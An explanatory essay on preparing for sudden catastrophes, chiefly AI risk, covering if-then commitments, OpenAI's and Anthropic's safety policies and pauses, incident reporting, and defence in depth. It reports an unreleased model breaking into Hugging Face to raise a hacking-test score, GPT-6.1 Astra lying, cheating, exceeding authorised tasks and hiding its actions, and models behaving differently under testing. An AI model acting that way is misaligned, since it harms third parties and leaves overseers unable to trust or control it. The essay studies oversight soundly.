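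The test stops rejecting unlikely dangers if somebody makes the loss large enough. With a loss of a billion instead of 1,000, a danger passes at a probability of about one in 100 million, and people can seldom rule out a story with that much confidence. But budgets are limited, so people have to compare dangers with each other. If two dangers would both end humanity, the loss is the same for both, so the comparison depends on how likely each danger is, how useful present work would be, and how much work others will do. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, if one danger is twice as likely as another but will receive ten times as much work, extra work on the less likely one is five times as valuable.

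People can also look for defences that help against many dangers at once. Suppose there are 100 dangers, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of 100. A separate defence against one danger costs 1 and saves about 0.2 on average, so none is worth buying. A shared defence that costs 5 and would stop half of the dangers saves about 10. Emergency food stocks and laboratories that can quickly develop new vaccines are plausible examples of shared defences. Ord favoured general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed people for the same reason, because they stay useful if a different danger arrives.

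General resources are not enough when the defence is specialised and slow to build. Money and trained engineers would not stop a comet that arrived before the engineers could finish a spacecraft. Building a specialised defence in advance makes most sense when people already know roughly what form the danger will take and expect less warning than the time needed to build it.

All these choices depend on probabilities that are often little better than guesses. For many of the worst dangers, informed people's estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt recommended more work on estimating these probabilities, partly because few people had tried. Such research costs far less than most defences and can show which ones are worth building.

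## Can preparation be tied to warning signs agreed in advance?

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated warning sign appears. People may still agree on such a promise when their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). He expects it to appeal both to people who think a dangerous ability is close, because they expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, and to people who think it is far off, because they expect the promise to require little more than testing.

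Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The warning sign is that a model's advice could give a malicious person a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A company promises to release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and to store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. Until it can meet both conditions, the company promises not to release or keep the model.

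The promise also needs a test that can stand in for building a real weapon. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play a future AI model in a chat to see where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were sets of questions, which are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably safe, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous, so Karnofsky suggests acting when a model seems to be getting close to dangerous abilities.

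How early a company needs to act depends on how long its response takes and how often it tests. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and the model's dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months. If the company noticed the warning sign at once, it could set its trigger at 31% of the dangerous level. If it tests every three months, the model may pass the trigger the day after a test, so the company has to allow nine months and set the trigger at about 18%.

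### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to hold back a model whose abilities reach a level called High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

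A model reaches Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

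OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold until 28 August. It then concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. It released Astra in September with limits on who could use the most powerful hacking abilities.

The promise worked in one important respect, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's safeguards now include monitoring the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed.

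The slowdown also had another cause. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a hacking test. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause training. This happened before the announcement about Astra, so nobody can tell how OpenAI would have responded to the threshold alone. The break-in also shows that a trigger does not protect against an ability nobody suspects.

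### When such a promise is enough

A sudden danger may leave no time to prepare once it is visible. An if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a particular step if an agreed warning sign appears, solves this problem only if the sign comes before the harm, the step is ready when the sign appears, and those who made the promise keep it even when doing so requires sacrifice.

A warning sign is only as reliable as the test for it, and a test may miss a sudden gain in capability or a model that behaves differently under testing. Karnofsky also thinks these commitments suit harms that arrive as a few discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. They would therefore do little about Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks or about gradual disempowerment.

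Making a pause the fallback partly solves the problem of readiness, because a company can stop training a model very quickly and without inventing anything. But a company that stops alone gains only as much time as its lead over its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a defence takes 24 months and a careless rival is six months behind, a company that pauses alone gains a quarter of the time needed.

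A joint pause could last longer, but it needs ways to check that everyone is complying. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that the world does not yet have the technical and political tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. An agreement to pause at a warning sign therefore depends on work done before the sign appears.

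Competition also makes the promise hard to keep. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought regulation would eventually have to replace such promises. He suggested that, in the meantime, they include an escape clause that lets a company drop its promise if a rival who does not follow similar rules is close to building a stronger model. This is reasonable for a single company, since its restraint would achieve little if the rival went ahead. But the clause also makes the promise least reliable when a rival is about to overtake the company.

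### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise seems to have helped with preparation, because Anthropic said several teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, and released it with the stricter safeguards that the policy required for that level. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier, exempted the company from having to secure itself against some threats from insiders.

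The larger change came on 24 February 2026, 29 months after the original promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy and no longer promised unconditionally to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents Anthropic's proposals for industry-wide safety as recommendations, and has a separate appendix on how the company's own commitments depend on competitors.

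The law does little to prevent such changes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but a company under pressure can still replace the promise with a weaker one.

Companies have also slowed down when no published threshold required it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which checked whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it disclosed what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had expected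 the model to be much better at working without human assistance. Giving that up is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real loss. However, the High and Critical levels concern what a model can do, so an outsider could not have used them to predict a decision based on how the model behaved.

Two months later, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic was preparing before any warning sign, as the argument from suddenness recommends.

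The delay gains very little time for anyone else. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the work leading to those capabilities does not stop. The delay was mainly meant to make the next AI model safer, which the estimate does not measure. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrived no later.

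A short wait can have more effect if it applies to every model. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research that improves capabilities. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. That is at least four times the effect of the six-week delay, because the wait slows every cycle of the feedback loop.

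Amodei proposes that the law should require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has argued could greatly reduce the risk.

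Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable and verifiable ones. The later decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic do not meet that need, because each company chose when to slow down and for how long, and could choose differently next time. Both companies now want shared rules. On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared in the news, OpenAI proposed common safety standards and limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*.

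### Getting the signs earlier

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the American aviation authorities set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that lets pilots describe their mistakes with some protection from punishment.

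Incident reporting for AI has the same purpose. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company may mistake a single strange failure for bad luck, but a regulator who receives similar reports from four companies can see a pattern. Reporting works best for dangers that produce small failures first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone might not make such mistakes.

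Whistleblower protection helps reveal warning signs that a company has seen but prefers not to publish. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they risked losing valuable shares if they refused. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it. SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Such protection costs the public very little, but employees can report only what they notice and understand.

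Auditors can look for warning signs that nobody inside a company has noticed. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally, and to publicly report serious incidents. He also wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test the models, and outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Lifland supports all of these measures, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else. They would be most useful for models that companies use for research before the public can see them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but METR's experience with the company shows that outsiders may see important evidence and still be unable to publish it.

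These policies can lengthen the warning time for many dangers, but they do not shorten the response time.

### Defences that work against many dangers

Some preparation is useful whatever the danger turns out to be. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide defences into three layers, all of which must fail for humanity to become extinct. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

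Suppose there is a 10% chance that prevention fails, a 20% chance that the response then fails, and a 5% chance that resilience fails after that. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three chances would halve the risk of extinction, but better prevention would also save people who would otherwise die in smaller catastrophes. Still, each layer usually gets harder to improve as people spend more on it, which is a reason to put some money into all three.

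Prevention tends to require the most knowledge of the particular danger, although some measures work against several. For example, better protection against theft keeps a dangerous AI model away from criminals, whether the model is good at hacking or at biology. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers ask for, which makes it harder to build many different pathogens, with or without AI.

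Vaccine development is an example of response. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus. Its plan for 2022 to 2026 had a budget of $3.5 billion. Karnofsky cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Assuming a 10% chance of a pandemic that bad during those five years, the plan would pay for itself if it reduced the damage by about 0.25%.

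Resilience takes the least foresight, because people would need food whether a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a crop disease ruined harvests. Switzerland requires importers to keep about three to four months' supply of many staples, and customers pay for the country's compulsory stocks through slightly higher prices, which add up to roughly 10 to 15 francs per person a year. Stocks like these would not last through several bad harvests. Feeding eight billion people on grain for a year would take about 1.75 billion tonnes, which would cost some $440 billion at $250 a tonne, excluding storage. It is much cheaper to plan how to ration food, move crops to warmer regions and turn animal feed into food for people.

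General defences are less reliable against an opponent who can plan than against a natural disaster such as a volcanic eruption. A hostile government might look for the weakest part of the food supply, and so might a misaligned AI system that was more capable than people. Vaccines and food stocks would still help against some of the things such a system could do, but they would be a poor substitute for preventing anyone from building it.

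### Stocks that decay and triggers that come too late

General preparation often decays between crises. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators, masks and other supplies for a pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain the hospitals and the stockpile, saving $5.8 million a year, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, officials were looking for ventilators again. Over nine years the state had saved about $52 million, around a quarter of what it had spent.

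Defences survive better when people use them in ordinary years. Swiss companies own most of the compulsory food stocks and sell the oldest goods as part of their normal business, so the food stays fresh. A laboratory that tests sewage for influenza every winter keeps its staff and equipment ready for a new virus. A spacecraft in storage has no everyday use, so its budget is easier to cut.

A fixed trigger can also delay action. In 2017 the World Bank set up insurance to send money quickly to poor countries during epidemics. It paid only if an outbreak met several conditions, including enough deaths in one country, at least 20 deaths in a second, continued growth and a minimum time since the outbreak began. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance never paid because too few people died in a second country. China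 had reported more than 250 deaths from COVID-19 by early February 2020, but the insurance paid out, about $196 million, only after an outside firm confirmed in mid-April that the pandemic had met every condition.

The conditions protected investors from paying for false alarms, but they delayed the money when it was needed. Paying out after any one of several signs would have been faster but caused more false alarms. A sensible plan therefore ties cheap steps, such as paying for tests or sending doctors, to weak signs and reserves expensive steps for strong signs.

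Companies can also game triggers. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI company that designs the test, runs it and decides what the result means could avoid a trigger without cheating so blatantly. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether a model had passed one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. A more independent judge would help, and so would treating the trigger as the latest time to act, without assuming that everything is safe until then.

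People may also reinterpret a sign when it arrives. *Retroactive if-then commitments* describes promises a careful person might have written in 2020, such as one to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. It argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should behave as if they had made those promises. This argument is weaker because anyone writing 2020's triggers today knows which ones have been met. Still, it is a good reason to write down the next triggers now, along with the result that would count as meeting each one.

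In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading training run that teaches models by trial and error. A company would need evidence of safety to continue, and the absence of a warning sign would not be enough. This addresses dangers that give few signs, although it would also delay some harmless models. OpenAI accepts that a fully rigorous case is still an aspiration. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would not depend on anyone's judgement about what a particular model can do.
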